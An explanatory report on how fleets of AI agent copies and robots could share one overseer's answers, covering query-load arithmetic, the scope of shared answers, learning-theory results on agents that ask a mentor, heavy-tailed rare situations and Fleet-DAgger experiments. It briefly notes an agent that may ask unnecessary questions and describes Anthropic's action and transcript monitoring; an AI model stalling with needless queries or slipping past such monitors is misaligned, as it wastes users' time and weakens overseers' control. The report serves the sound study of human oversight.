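# Sharing one overseer's answer across many copies of an AI agent

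## When many copies of one agent have the same question

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as running code, editing files, sending messages or steering a vehicle, toward a goal someone has set for it. Many developers design their agents to stop when unsure and ask an overseer, who may be one person, a committee or a company desk. A company may run thousands of copies of the same agent at once. The copies all start from the same policy, which is the agent's way of choosing an action in a given situation, so they tend to be unsure about the same things. The overseer can answer the same question each time a copy asks it, or answer once and let the other copies use that answer. Sharing the answer saves a great deal of labour, but copies will then act on it in situations the overseer never looked at.

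In this report, a copy is one running instance of an agent, and a fleet is a set of copies working in parallel on separate tasks. A query is a request from a copy to the overseer. The query load is the number of queries from the whole fleet that reach overseers in a given time.

### Why agents ask, and who answers

An agent may not know what the person wants, may lack a fact or a password, or may know what to do but lack the authority to do it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, the most common reason for stopping is to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). The agent also stops to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), request credentials or access (12%), and get approval before an action (11%). These figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used a sample of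 500,000 completed turns. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. Claude, the model that runs Claude Code, sorted the turns, so the figures rely on its labels for its own behaviour.

An answer to one copy's question is not always useful to the others. Permission to run a test suite would probably apply to most copies in the same company, but a choice between two designs for one user's web page applies only to that user, and a password given to one copy is not meant for all of them.

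In Claude Code, the user who started the session answers the agent's questions. Elsewhere, the overseer may be an employee who supervises many agents or a remote operator who assists a vehicle or robot from a distance. Researchers who prove theorems about agents that ask for help call the overseer a mentor.

Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that the model may stop at the wrong moments and "may ask unnecessary questions". The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how many it needed to ask.

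The total number of queries is the number of copies multiplied by the number of questions each copy asks. Questions per copy may well be falling. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, though interventions can include times when a user steps in unasked. If the number of sessions rose by about two thirds over the same period, the total number of interventions would stay about the same.

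The number of agents is already large. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. The platform may run more than one version of the model, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the number of copies in the strict sense.

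The number of people has not grown to match the number of agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1, and they call human attention "the bottleneck for agent output". Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports, from the same study, that Claude spends around 80% of interactive session time waiting for human input. The Fortune reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead gives the 80% as a share of delays, which is a weaker claim. In either case, some of the waiting is presumably time between the agent finishing and the user giving it something new to do, rather than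 time spent waiting for answers.

### The two extremes

In a hypothetical fleet, 1,000 copies of an agent each have two questions a day, and each question takes an overseer three minutes to answer. If no copy can use another's answer, the overseers must answer 2,000 questions a day. That takes 100 hours, the full working day of twelve or thirteen people. The work grows in proportion to the fleet, so 30,000 copies would send 60,000 questions a day and keep 375 people busy.

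Now suppose that the 2,000 questions concern only 50 distinct situations, that every copy can recognise a situation the overseer has already dealt with, and that each answer reaches all the copies immediately. The overseer then has only 50 queries to answer, which takes one person two and a half hours, and the copies have nothing left to ask the next day. Another thousand copies would add no queries if they met the same 50 situations, because the number of queries depends on how many distinct situations arise, not on how many copies there are.

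Real fleets lie between these extremes because new situations keep coming up, answers take time to arrive and spread, and an answer may not fit the next case.

Suppose 95% of the questions concern the 50 familiar situations and 5% concern something no copy has met before. After the first day, the overseer no longer has to answer the familiar ones, but 100 new questions still arrive daily, and a fleet of 2,000 copies would send 200. Sharing cuts the load by 95%, but the load still grows in proportion to the number of copies. Whether the share of new questions would stay at 5% has to be measured. A larger fleet might run out of new situations sooner, since what is new to one copy is often familiar to another, or its owner might assign the extra copies to new kinds of work.

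Delay matters less when questions come in evenly. Each of the 50 situations comes up 40 times a day, or once every 36 minutes. If ten minutes pass between the first query and every copy having the answer, the overseer can expect about 14 duplicates across all 50 situations. If six hours pass, ten more copies run into each situation, and the first day's total rises from 50 queries to 550. Even spacing is an optimistic assumption, though. A broken server can cause hundreds of copies to run into the same situation in the same minute, and all of them will ask before anyone has replied, much as Waymo's driverless taxis did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. A system that recognised the duplicates could show the overseer one question instead of hundreds, but the copies would still have to wait for the answer.

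### Three ways to pass an answer on

How well an answer fits the next case depends partly on the form in which other copies receive it.

The most literal method is to store past questions with the overseer's answers. A copy with a question checks the store first and asks the overseer only if it finds no match. If it finds one, it receives the overseer's unaltered answer to the earlier question. The method's usefulness depends on how it matches questions. A store that requires identical wording will miss most repeats, but if it accepts similar questions, someone has to decide how similar they must be. The store's operator can easily withdraw an answer by deleting its entry, and the next copy to meet the situation will ask the overseer again. If the store also logs each use, the operator can find the copies that relied on a bad answer, although deleting the entry does not undo what they did.

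A rule, by contrast, goes out to every copy in advance, including copies that would never have asked. Suppose a copy asks whether it may install a certain software package, and the overseer says yes. Somebody then turns that answer into a rule that copies may install any package from the company's own registry. The rule permits much more than the overseer approved, since the overseer looked at one package and the registry may hold thousands. But people can read a rule and object to it before any copy acts on it. To withdraw it, the operator sends a replacement to every copy, though a copy that is out of contact or halfway through a long task may keep following the old rule for some time.

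A standing approval is a rule of this kind, a permission that stays in force for later actions of a stated sort. Some are very broad, such as full auto-approve in Claude Code, which users can turn on instead of approving each action by hand, the default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by the time they reach 750. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers. Anthropic's explanation is that people move from checking every step beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though interruptions would also rise if auto-approved work went wrong more often. Each of these approvals covers one user's own work, but an equally broad approval for a whole fleet would apply to thousands of copies.

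Retraining changes the policy itself. The developer collects the overseer's answers as examples, adjusts the model's internal parameters until its behaviour agrees with those answers, and starts new copies from the adjusted version. The new copies have somewhat different tendencies rather than a stored answer or rule, and these tendencies will show up even in situations unlike any of the examples. This is useful because few people could write down all the rules that ten thousand corrections imply. However, it also makes a single answer hard to withdraw, because there is no entry to delete. The developer can return to the previous version and lose whatever else the same round of training taught, or train again without the bad answer and then test whether the behaviour has gone. Either way, copies already running have to restart from the repaired version.

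### Needless queries and misapplied answers

Whichever method the operator uses, a shared answer has a scope, which is the set of situations in which the copies treat it as valid. The matching threshold sets the scope of an answer kept in a store, and the wording sets the scope of a rule. After retraining, nobody can state the scope exactly, so the developer has to find its limits by testing.

A copy can make two kinds of error. It can send a needless query, asking the overseer a question when an earlier answer would have served. It can also misapply an answer, using a shared answer where the overseer, if asked, would have answered differently.

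Suppose an overseer lets one copy delete the files in a project's build folder, which holds a program's intermediate files. Over the next month, other copies want to delete files in 100 more or less similar cases. The overseer would say yes again in 85 of them and no in the other 15, for instance because a colleague keeps results in the folder. The table gives three possible scopes for the original "yes", each wider than the one above it. These numbers are also invented.

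| Scope of the "yes" | Cases covered | Queries sent | Needless queries | Misapplied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build folders in the same project | 40 | 60 | 45 | 0 |
| Build folders in any project | 80 | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Any folder whose files look temporary | 100 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The pattern holds whatever the numbers are. Each case added to an answer's scope removes a needless query if the overseer would have given the same answer there, and otherwise adds a misapplied answer. So widening the scope can never increase needless queries or reduce misapplied answers.

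The operator could do better on both counts by redrawing the scope instead of widening it. The new scope could include build folders in any project, but only those where the build can recreate every file. To draw that line, the operator needs some idea of why the overseer said yes, which a bare "yes" does not provide. An overseer who spends an extra minute explaining the reason may prevent many later queries.

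How widely to share an answer depends on how much harm the errors do. Moving from the first row of the table to the second saves 40 queries, or 120 minutes at three minutes each, and adds 4 misapplied answers. The move is worthwhile if a misapplied answer takes less than 30 minutes to fix on average. Wrongly deleting files that have a backup probably takes less time than that to fix, but wrongly deleting the only record of a week's experiments takes more. More generally, a copy should use the shared answer when the chance that it doesn't fit, multiplied by the harm if it doesn't, is less than the burden of asking. This chance is hard for the copy to estimate because it was already unsure about the situation.

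Overseers also notice needless queries much more readily than misapplied answers. They see every needless query, and if irritated will soon ask for answers to have a wider scope, but a misapplied answer produces no query. A lone agent that misapplies an answer might take only one wrong action. In a fleet, every copy that meets the situation repeats the mistake until someone withdraws the answer. If the situation occurs 40 times a day and the mistake takes three days to find, it will have happened 120 times.

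Finding such mistakes therefore requires some check other than the queries themselves. Mint describes two that Anthropic runs on its internal platform. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000. A separate system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. Anthropic designed this monitoring to catch immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. A copy deleting a folder because of a "yes" given to another copy might well count as neither.

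## A formal agent that asks a mentor, run as many copies

Learning theory also addresses how far one answer can safely be applied. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a single agent that learns as it acts, can ask a mentor what to do at any step, and must avoid irreparable mistakes. They prove that under certain conditions the agent can ask less and less often and still end up almost as safe as the mentor. They do not consider copies of the agent, but simple arithmetic extends their result to many copies and suggests that a shared memory may save far fewer questions than one would hope.

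### The model

The agent works through T steps. At each step it receives an input of n numbers that describe its situation, so every situation is a point in n-dimensional space. The agent then either chooses an action itself or queries the mentor. If it queries, it learns what the mentor would do and does that. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be perfect.

Each action's payoff is the chance, between 0 and 1, of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error. Since one catastrophe is enough to ruin everything, Plaut and colleagues multiply the payoffs instead of adding them, and the product is the agent's chance of getting through all T steps without one. An agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance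 of avoiding one over 10,000 steps.

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 99% and the agent with 95%, the regret is four percentage points. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to shrink towards zero as T grows, and the number of queries to grow more slowly than T, so that the share of steps at which the agent asks also shrinks towards zero. Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step shrink, which would allow any number of accidents as long as they became rarer.

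### The cost of reusing an answer

The agent can only ask less if an answer about one input is worth something at another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about this local generalization. Suppose the mentor has given an answer at input x′ and the agent now faces input x. Write m(x) for the mentor's action at x and μ(x, y) for the payoff of action y there. The assumption is that, for some constant L,

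|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′).

So using the old answer at the new input raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the old and new inputs. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.01, the extra risk on that step is at most 0.001.

This limits harm but doesn't establish that the answer is right. The mentor might well have acted differently at x, but an answer taken from close by can do only a little damage if the agent misapplies it. The limit applies to each use separately, though. A thousand misapplied answers, each with a 0.001 risk of catastrophe, together carry a 63% risk.

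Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on which numbers describe the situation. Suppose an agent describes a folder by its name and size. A folder with the only record of a week's experiments may then be very close to a harmless build folder, and the assumption won't hold for any moderate value of L. If the description also records whether the build can recreate every file, the two folders are far apart and a moderate L is enough. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the description or the value of L, but it must be able to measure reliably how far the current input is from the nearest relevant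 one it has asked about.

### Why the mentor's policy has to be learnable

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's queries grow more slowly than T, its worst-case regret tends to 1 as T grows. In some environments, then, the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even when the inputs are random points between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

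The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in the next. The risky action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so the risk never jumps and local generalization holds.

In a run of a million steps split into 10,000 sections, with L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections without an answer. It guesses wrong in about half of those, which means acting wrongly at about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, so over 450,000 steps the agent has about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe. Asking 10,000 well-placed questions, at 1% of its steps, would have made it safe. The proof accounts for this by using more sections for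 longer runs, so that the number of sections always outgrows the number of questions.

The positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows and is simple enough to learn. A common measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Plaut and colleagues require a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs, meaning inputs that are not too concentrated in any small region. Alternatively, the class can have a finite Littlestone dimension. This condition is stricter, but under it the result holds even if an adversary chooses every input after watching what the agent has done.

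### How the agent decides when to ask

The basic version of the algorithm handles two possible actions, and the paper extends it to more. It works like this:

1. Before it starts, the agent draws up a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each the same weight.
2. At each step, with a fixed probability, it asks the mentor as a routine check. It then lowers the weight of candidates that would have acted differently from the mentor.
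3. When it makes no routine check, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and sees which action that candidate proposes.
4. It looks through its stored answers for the nearest input at which the mentor chose the same action. If that input is farther away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer.
5. If the input is near enough, the agent takes the proposed action without asking.

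A stored answer thus works as a precedent. The agent uses its weighted candidates to select an action, then takes it only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a nearby situation.

The routine checks keep the number of mistakes down, and the threshold limits how much each mistake adds to the risk. For a run of a million steps with one-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the threshold is 1/10,000. The agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most L/10,000 to the risk, so the total added risk is at most L/100.

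In general, for n-dimensional inputs, regret is at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is at most on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both bounds also contain logarithms and constants that depend on the complexity of the policy class and the smoothness of the inputs. The query bound grows as T^(5/6) for one-dimensional inputs and as T^(41/42), which is nearly linear, for ten-dimensional inputs.

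Most of this comes from routine checks, not unfamiliar inputs. In a run of T steps with n-dimensional inputs, the probability of a check at each step is T^(−1/(4n+2)). Over a million steps, that is 10% for one dimension, 53% for five and 72% for ten. The theorem covers the ten-dimensional case, but an agent that asks its mentor at 72% of steps is hardly self-sufficient.

In the 2025 follow-up, the agent's actions now affect which situations it meets next, and it has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor from the same place and compare what each earns on its own path, so an early mistake that traps the agent counts against it at every later step. The number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), somewhat more slowly than before. Plaut and colleagues call this "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and say the algorithm is not ready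 for practical use. It also depends on measuring distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, something nobody knows how to build.

The paper suggests greatly reducing the number of queries by starting the agent with existing data, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions. A newly launched copy could start with the answers its fleet has already collected.

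### From one agent to a fleet

These theorems cover a single agent, so the result for many copies below is an arithmetic extrapolation, not a proven one. Suppose one copy needs C·T^α queries in T steps, where C and α are constants. N copies that share nothing need N·C·T^α queries in total. If N copies with a common memory behave like one agent that takes all NT steps in turn, they need C·(NT)^α queries, which is N^(α−1) times as many as without sharing.

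For 1,000 copies, the shared total is about 3% of the separate total if α is 0.5, but about 50% if α is 0.9. Most of the exponents that Plaut and colleagues prove are toward the high end, where sharing reduces the total less.

| Dimensions of the input | Exponent, 2024 paper | Shared queries as % of separate | Exponent, 2025 follow-up | Shared queries as % of separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 32% | 3/4 | 18% |
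| 2 | 9/10 | 50% | 5/6 | 32% |
| 5 | 21/22 | 73% | 11/12 | 56% |
| 10 | 41/42 | 85% | 21/22 | 73% |

The total number of queries also keeps rising with N. At α = 0.9, a fleet of 1,000 copies with a common memory sends about 500 times as many queries as a single copy, and doubling the fleet raises the total by 87%. The total stays flat only if α is zero, as in the imaginary fleet with 50 situations and no new ones.

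Sharing also tightens the limit on the fleet's risk of catastrophe, which may matter more than the saving in labour. Suppose 1,000 copies run for a million steps each, with one-dimensional inputs and L = 1. If they share nothing, each copy's extra risk of catastrophe is at most 1/100, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding that up over 1,000 copies gives a limit of 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With a common memory, the fleet is like one agent running for a billion steps, and the extra risk that any copy causes a catastrophe is at most 1/1,000. Under this algorithm, separate copies would have to ask at every step to meet the same limit.

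To get this safety, however, the copies must be stricter about precedents. The threshold falls from 1/10,000 for a copy on its own to 1/1,000,000 for the fleet, because a bigger fleet has more chances to misapply each answer. The formal model therefore implies that the scope of each answer should narrow as the fleet grows, even though an operator with more copies and more questions will be tempted to widen it.

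These percentages compare two upper bounds, and the true number of queries could be well below either. With this algorithm, the agent does make routine checks at the stated rate, because it makes them with a fixed probability whatever it meets, but Plaut and colleagues don't show that the best possible algorithm would need so many.

C is also unlikely to stay the same. An owner who adds copies will often give them new kinds of work, which spreads the inputs over a wider area. In five dimensions, doubling the spread multiplies the limit on queries about unfamiliar inputs by 32. The model also has a single mentor whose policy never changes, whereas a large fleet may have dozens of overseers who disagree and sometimes change their minds.

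### Copies that ask at the same time

The arithmetic also assumes that each answer reaches the common memory before the next step begins. Real answers take longer, so the memory doesn't help when many copies ask the same question at nearly the same time, as can happen when a server breaks. The delay matters less for routine checks, because each copy makes them at random times.

Research on learning with several agents or with slow feedback gives some idea of how much this matters, though most of it measures regret rather than the number of questions. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the effect of delay depends on where the inputs come from. If they are drawn at random from a stable source, delay adds a fixed amount to the regret, which matters less the longer the agent runs. If an adversary picks them, delay multiplies the regret,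 and running longer does not reduce the effect. A fleet doing routine work is probably closer to the stable case. When all the copies run into the same outage, their inputs are no longer independent, though they are not exactly adversarial.

*Cooperative Online Learning* (2019) comes closer to the fleet arithmetic. It considers N agents that work on a common problem and pass feedback to their neighbours in a network. If each agent learns alone, with regret proportional to the square root of its own number of steps, their combined regret is at most on the order of √(NT), where T now counts the steps of all the agents together. A single agent that took all those steps would have regret on the order of √T. For N = 1,000, that is about 3% of the bound for agents learning alone, which is the α = 0.5 case again. But when the losses can follow any pattern, it is not obvious that one agent's feedback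 will help another.

Copies with identical information can also be redundant. In *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), parallel agents shared their data while learning to balance a pole on a moving cart. Under one method, every agent drew the same conclusion from the shared data and then explored in the same way, and adding more agents improved the result slowly or not at all. Under another, each agent was given its own random variation and kept it, and performance rose quickly as agents were added. These agents learned by trial and error and had no mentor, but copies that start from one policy have a similar problem, because a hundred copies that ask about the same input get only one answer between them.

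Even when the total number of questions falls, they may also be split unevenly among the copies. *Incentivized Collaboration in Active Learning* (2023) counts the questions each agent has to ask when several pool their answers, and calls a joint method individually rational if no agent would need fewer questions on its own. An overseer who answers for the whole fleet can ignore the split and look only at the total. The split matters when each copy has its own user, as in Claude Code, because a user whose copy tends to meet new situations first will answer questions mostly for the benefit of others.

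A copy that cannot get an answer in time may be able to do nothing instead. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor, partly because giving every deployed system its own human supervisor may be impractical as the number of systems grows. The agent can follow an existing policy, which might go arbitrarily badly, or abstain for a reward of zero. It follows the policy only on inputs close enough to familiar ones, and only where experience hasn't shown that doing so causes harm.

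However, the agent learns nothing when it abstains, and Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee good results if every input is far from anything familiar. Abstaining also has to be safe. When a coding agent waits before deleting a file, someone usually loses only a few minutes, but a car that waits in the middle of a junction is a hazard.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that asks for help without measuring distances. The agent keeps many models of how the world might work and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. At each step it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set level, say 95%, and looks for the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

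To decide whether to ask, the agent picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. If this estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor decide. It also lets the mentor decide when every plan it could follow has a worst-case value of zero.

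Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking goes to zero and that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor. They do not prove how quickly this happens, so their results give no exponent to use for a fleet. The total number of questions may still grow without limit. For example, an agent that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and 20,000 in its first hundred million. The agent would also take far too much computation to run unless its collection of models were very simple.

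The safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause an event that has never happened, even if its designers never thought of that event. This works because the agent always keeps a model in which all goes well until the event occurs and every reward afterwards is zero. In that model, any plan that causes the event is worthless, so the agent either avoids such plans or asks the mentor. If the mentor then causes the event and the rewards continue, the agent can rule the model out.

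Cohen and Hutter consider a single agent with a single history. If a fleet merged the histories of all its copies, one mentor's decision would set a precedent for every copy. Once the mentor had deleted a folder on behalf of one copy, "deleting a folder" would no longer be unprecedented for any of them. The guarantee would still cover "deleting a folder that holds the only record of someone's results", which would remain unprecedented. But it would probably be weaker for that event, because its strength depends on how much probability the agent gave the corresponding model at the start, and models of narrowly defined events tend to get less.

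### When new situations keep coming

Sharing works best if the agents gradually stop meeting new kinds of situations. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this may not happen on roads, because rare driving situations may have a heavy tail. Each situation would be so unlikely that a developer would probably never see it in testing, but there would be so many that together they pose a serious risk. Repeatedly testing a car on the road and fixing each failure might then never make it safe enough.

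In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) illustrated this with a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, all equally rare, testing uncovers 1% of them. Fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

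With the same numbers, suppose each car asks a remote operator about a surprise only when the fleet's memory has no answer for that kind. The fleet meets about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds, the cars ask about 100 questions and the memory answers the other 900. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 995 of the surprises are new, so the memory answers only about five. A larger fleet would cover the billion miles sooner but would still ask about 995 questions.

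α depends largely on how quickly frequency drops off from common situations to rare ones. Suppose the situations are ranked from most to least common, and the frequency of the one at rank k is proportional to 1/k^s, for some s above 1. The number of different situations in T encounters then grows roughly as T^(1/s). If s is 2, α is 0.5 and sharing saves a great deal. If s is 1.1, α is about 0.91 and sharing saves less than half, even with 1,000 copies. With a heavy tail, the query rate still falls, but very slowly, so the total number of queries grows almost in proportion to the number of copies.

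Koopman's car and the agent of Plaut and colleagues differ in whether rare situations are close to one another. In Koopman's example, a fix for one kind of surprise does nothing for the rest. Under local generalization, an answer applies to all nearby situations, so a thousand surprises that lie close together might need only a few answers.

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes cases that look alike but call for different behaviour. If someone is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round. To distinguish these cases, a description has to include the clothing, the base of the pole, the roadworks around the corner and probably much else. Each addition raises n and pushes α closer to 1. A cruder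 description lowers α, but the car may then drive at the construction worker.

Koopman also points out that a robotaxi has to recognize when it needs help, and that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not seen. A car that does not recognize an unfamiliar situation sends no query, so a falling query rate may reflect overconfidence as well as learning. The theorems rule this out by assuming that the agent has a perfect measure of distance.

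He made up the figure of 100,000 kinds of surprise, and his own slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He still expects robotaxis to need remote assistants for a long time, and thinks it will easily be a decade before people can live with the remaining risk of new situations, if they ever can. Office work or programming may have a lighter tail than city streets, because people can restrict what an agent works on in a way they cannot restrict traffic.

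The operator of a fleet could estimate α from its own records by counting the new questions that reach overseers as the total work grows. If doubling the work raises that count by 41%, α is about 0.5, and if the increase is 87%, α is about 0.9. The fall in interventions per session among Anthropic's staff can't replace this count, because it doesn't separate new questions from repeated ones and because more skilful users or easier tasks could have caused it.

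## Robot fleets that retrain on human corrections

Robotics researchers have built fleets that share human corrections through retraining. When a robot gets into difficulty, a person temporarily takes control, and the policy shared by all the robots is then retrained on what the person did. This is similar to one overseer answering many copies of an agent, except that the person takes over instead of replying, and the correction teaches robots how to do something rather than whether they are allowed to do it. If sharing works, each robot should need less help as the others collect corrections. Most of the experiments don't measure this effect, but a few report enough data to estimate it roughly.

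### One policy, many robots and a few people

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the formal description that later work builds on, and calls the problem interactive fleet learning. N robots run the same policy in separate workspaces, and M people help them, where M is much smaller than N. Each person can help one robot at a time, either by teleoperating it (steering it by remote control through a difficult part of the task) or by carrying out a hard reset, such as standing a fallen robot back up.

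After a person teleoperates a robot, the system adds each situation and the action the person chose to a dataset for the whole fleet, then retrains the policy on it. A reset takes a person's time but adds nothing to the dataset, so it doesn't help the other robots.

DAgger (dataset aggregation) is an older method for training a single learner. A robot trained only on human demonstrations has data mostly from situations that a competent person gets into. One small error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes bigger errors. With DAgger, an expert chooses the right action in the situations that the robot itself gets into, and the robot retrains on all the data collected so far.

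In a popular variant, HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and steps in when it is about to fail. According to *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026), this requires an expert to monitor each robot continuously, so each expert can in effect oversee only one robot. In that paper's method, a robot calls for help when the forces it measures differ from those it predicted, which lets one expert oversee several robots.

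In Hoque and colleagues' system, the robots also ask for help themselves. At every step, a program gives each robot a priority score based on its situation and the current policy, and sends free overseers to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if an overseer is free. An overseer who starts helping a robot stays for a minimum time, so that overseers don't keep switching between robots.

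Hoque and colleagues propose a scoring rule called C.U.R., which ranks broken-down robots first, uncertain robots second and robots at risk of breaking down third. To measure uncertainty, they train several neural networks on different parts of the data and check how far the networks' proposed actions differ. To measure risk, they use another network trained on past breakdowns. For an initial period, however, the rule leaves broken-down robots where they are. Robots with little training would soon break down again, so the overseers' time is better spent on corrections that teach the whole fleet.

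This arrangement limits how much work people do, however many robots need help. With 100 robots and ten overseers, at most 10% of the robots can get help at any moment. The others wait, as Waymo's taxis had to during the San Francisco blackout, or continue without help. The hours people work can therefore stay flat while the number of queries rises.

### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues judge each way of allocating overseers by its return on human effort, averaged over possible runs:

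return on human effort = (M / N) × (total reward of all robots) / (1 + total human time)

Human time counts every step that an overseer spends on a robot, including resets. The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. Without it, the formula is the reward per robot divided by the human time per overseer.

In the experiments, a robot earns a reward of 1 for each completed task, and the unit of human time is 100 steps. Suppose 100 robots complete 600 tasks while ten overseers spend 40,000 steps helping them. The return is 10/100 × 600/(1 + 400), or 0.15. A more selective rule might lead to 500 tasks with 20,000 steps of help, for a return of 10/100 × 500/(1 + 200), or 0.25. The second rule scores higher although the robots complete fewer tasks, which makes sense if the owner is short of people's time. Hoque and colleagues suggest that one might instead minimise breakdowns where they are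 dangerous.

An owner can't use the measure to work out how much help sharing saves. Suppose the fleet under the second rule doubles, so that 200 robots complete 1,000 tasks. If sharing works perfectly, the same ten people still provide only 20,000 steps of help, and the return is 0.25. If sharing achieves nothing, the robots need 40,000 steps of help, so the owner hires ten more people, and the return is again 0.25.

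### A hundred simulated robots

Hoque and colleagues tested C.U.R. on 100 simulated robots over 10,000 steps in three environments: a walking humanoid, a walking four-legged robot, and a four-fingered hand that manipulates a cube. The ten overseers were also programs that had already learned the task by trial and error. The researchers compared C.U.R. with random allocation of overseers and with two methods adapted from single-robot use, one ranking robots by uncertainty and the other by uncertainty combined with the chance of failing the task. In a further comparison, the robots learned only from demonstrations and the overseers only performed resets. To make this comparison fair, the robots received enough extra demonstrations to match the average amount of human time that C.U.R. used.

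C.U.R. had up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of other methods, and the fleet completed more tasks with it in all three environments. The return also rose over time, so the policy improved faster than the hours of human help increased.

Afterwards the researchers ran each trained policy for another 10,000 steps, with the overseers allowed only to reset robots. This test is the paper's most direct evidence on whether robots came to need less help. Resets per robot are the paper's totals divided by 100.

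| Task | Measure | Demonstrations only | Random allocation | C.U.R. | The overseer's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Tasks completed | 0 | 746 | 771 | 894 |
| Humanoid | Resets per robot | 119 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Four-legged robot | Tasks completed | 33 | 207 | 257 | 293 |
| Four-legged robot | Resets per robot | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Hand with cube | Tasks completed | 70 | 7,360 | 6,033 | 21,609 |
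| Hand with cube | Resets per robot | 5.2 | 29.5 | 23.4 | 12.0 |

On the two walking tasks, robots trained with C.U.R. needed 98% and 94% fewer resets than robots trained on demonstrations alone. Robot hands trained with corrections needed more resets than those trained without them, probably because a hand that can turn the cube makes many more attempts and has more chances to drop it. However, their resets per completed task fell from about 7.5 to 0.4.

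Surprisingly, random allocation came close to C.U.R. on the humanoid and produced a better policy for the hand. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having corrections to learn from, regardless of which robot receives them.

The study compares ways of allocating human attention, and every method in it trains one policy for the whole fleet, so the results don't show how many queries sharing saves. To measure that, someone would have to run the same fleet with each robot learning only from its own corrections, count the requests for help in both cases, and repeat this with fleets of several sizes. The benchmark software is public, so this should be feasible.

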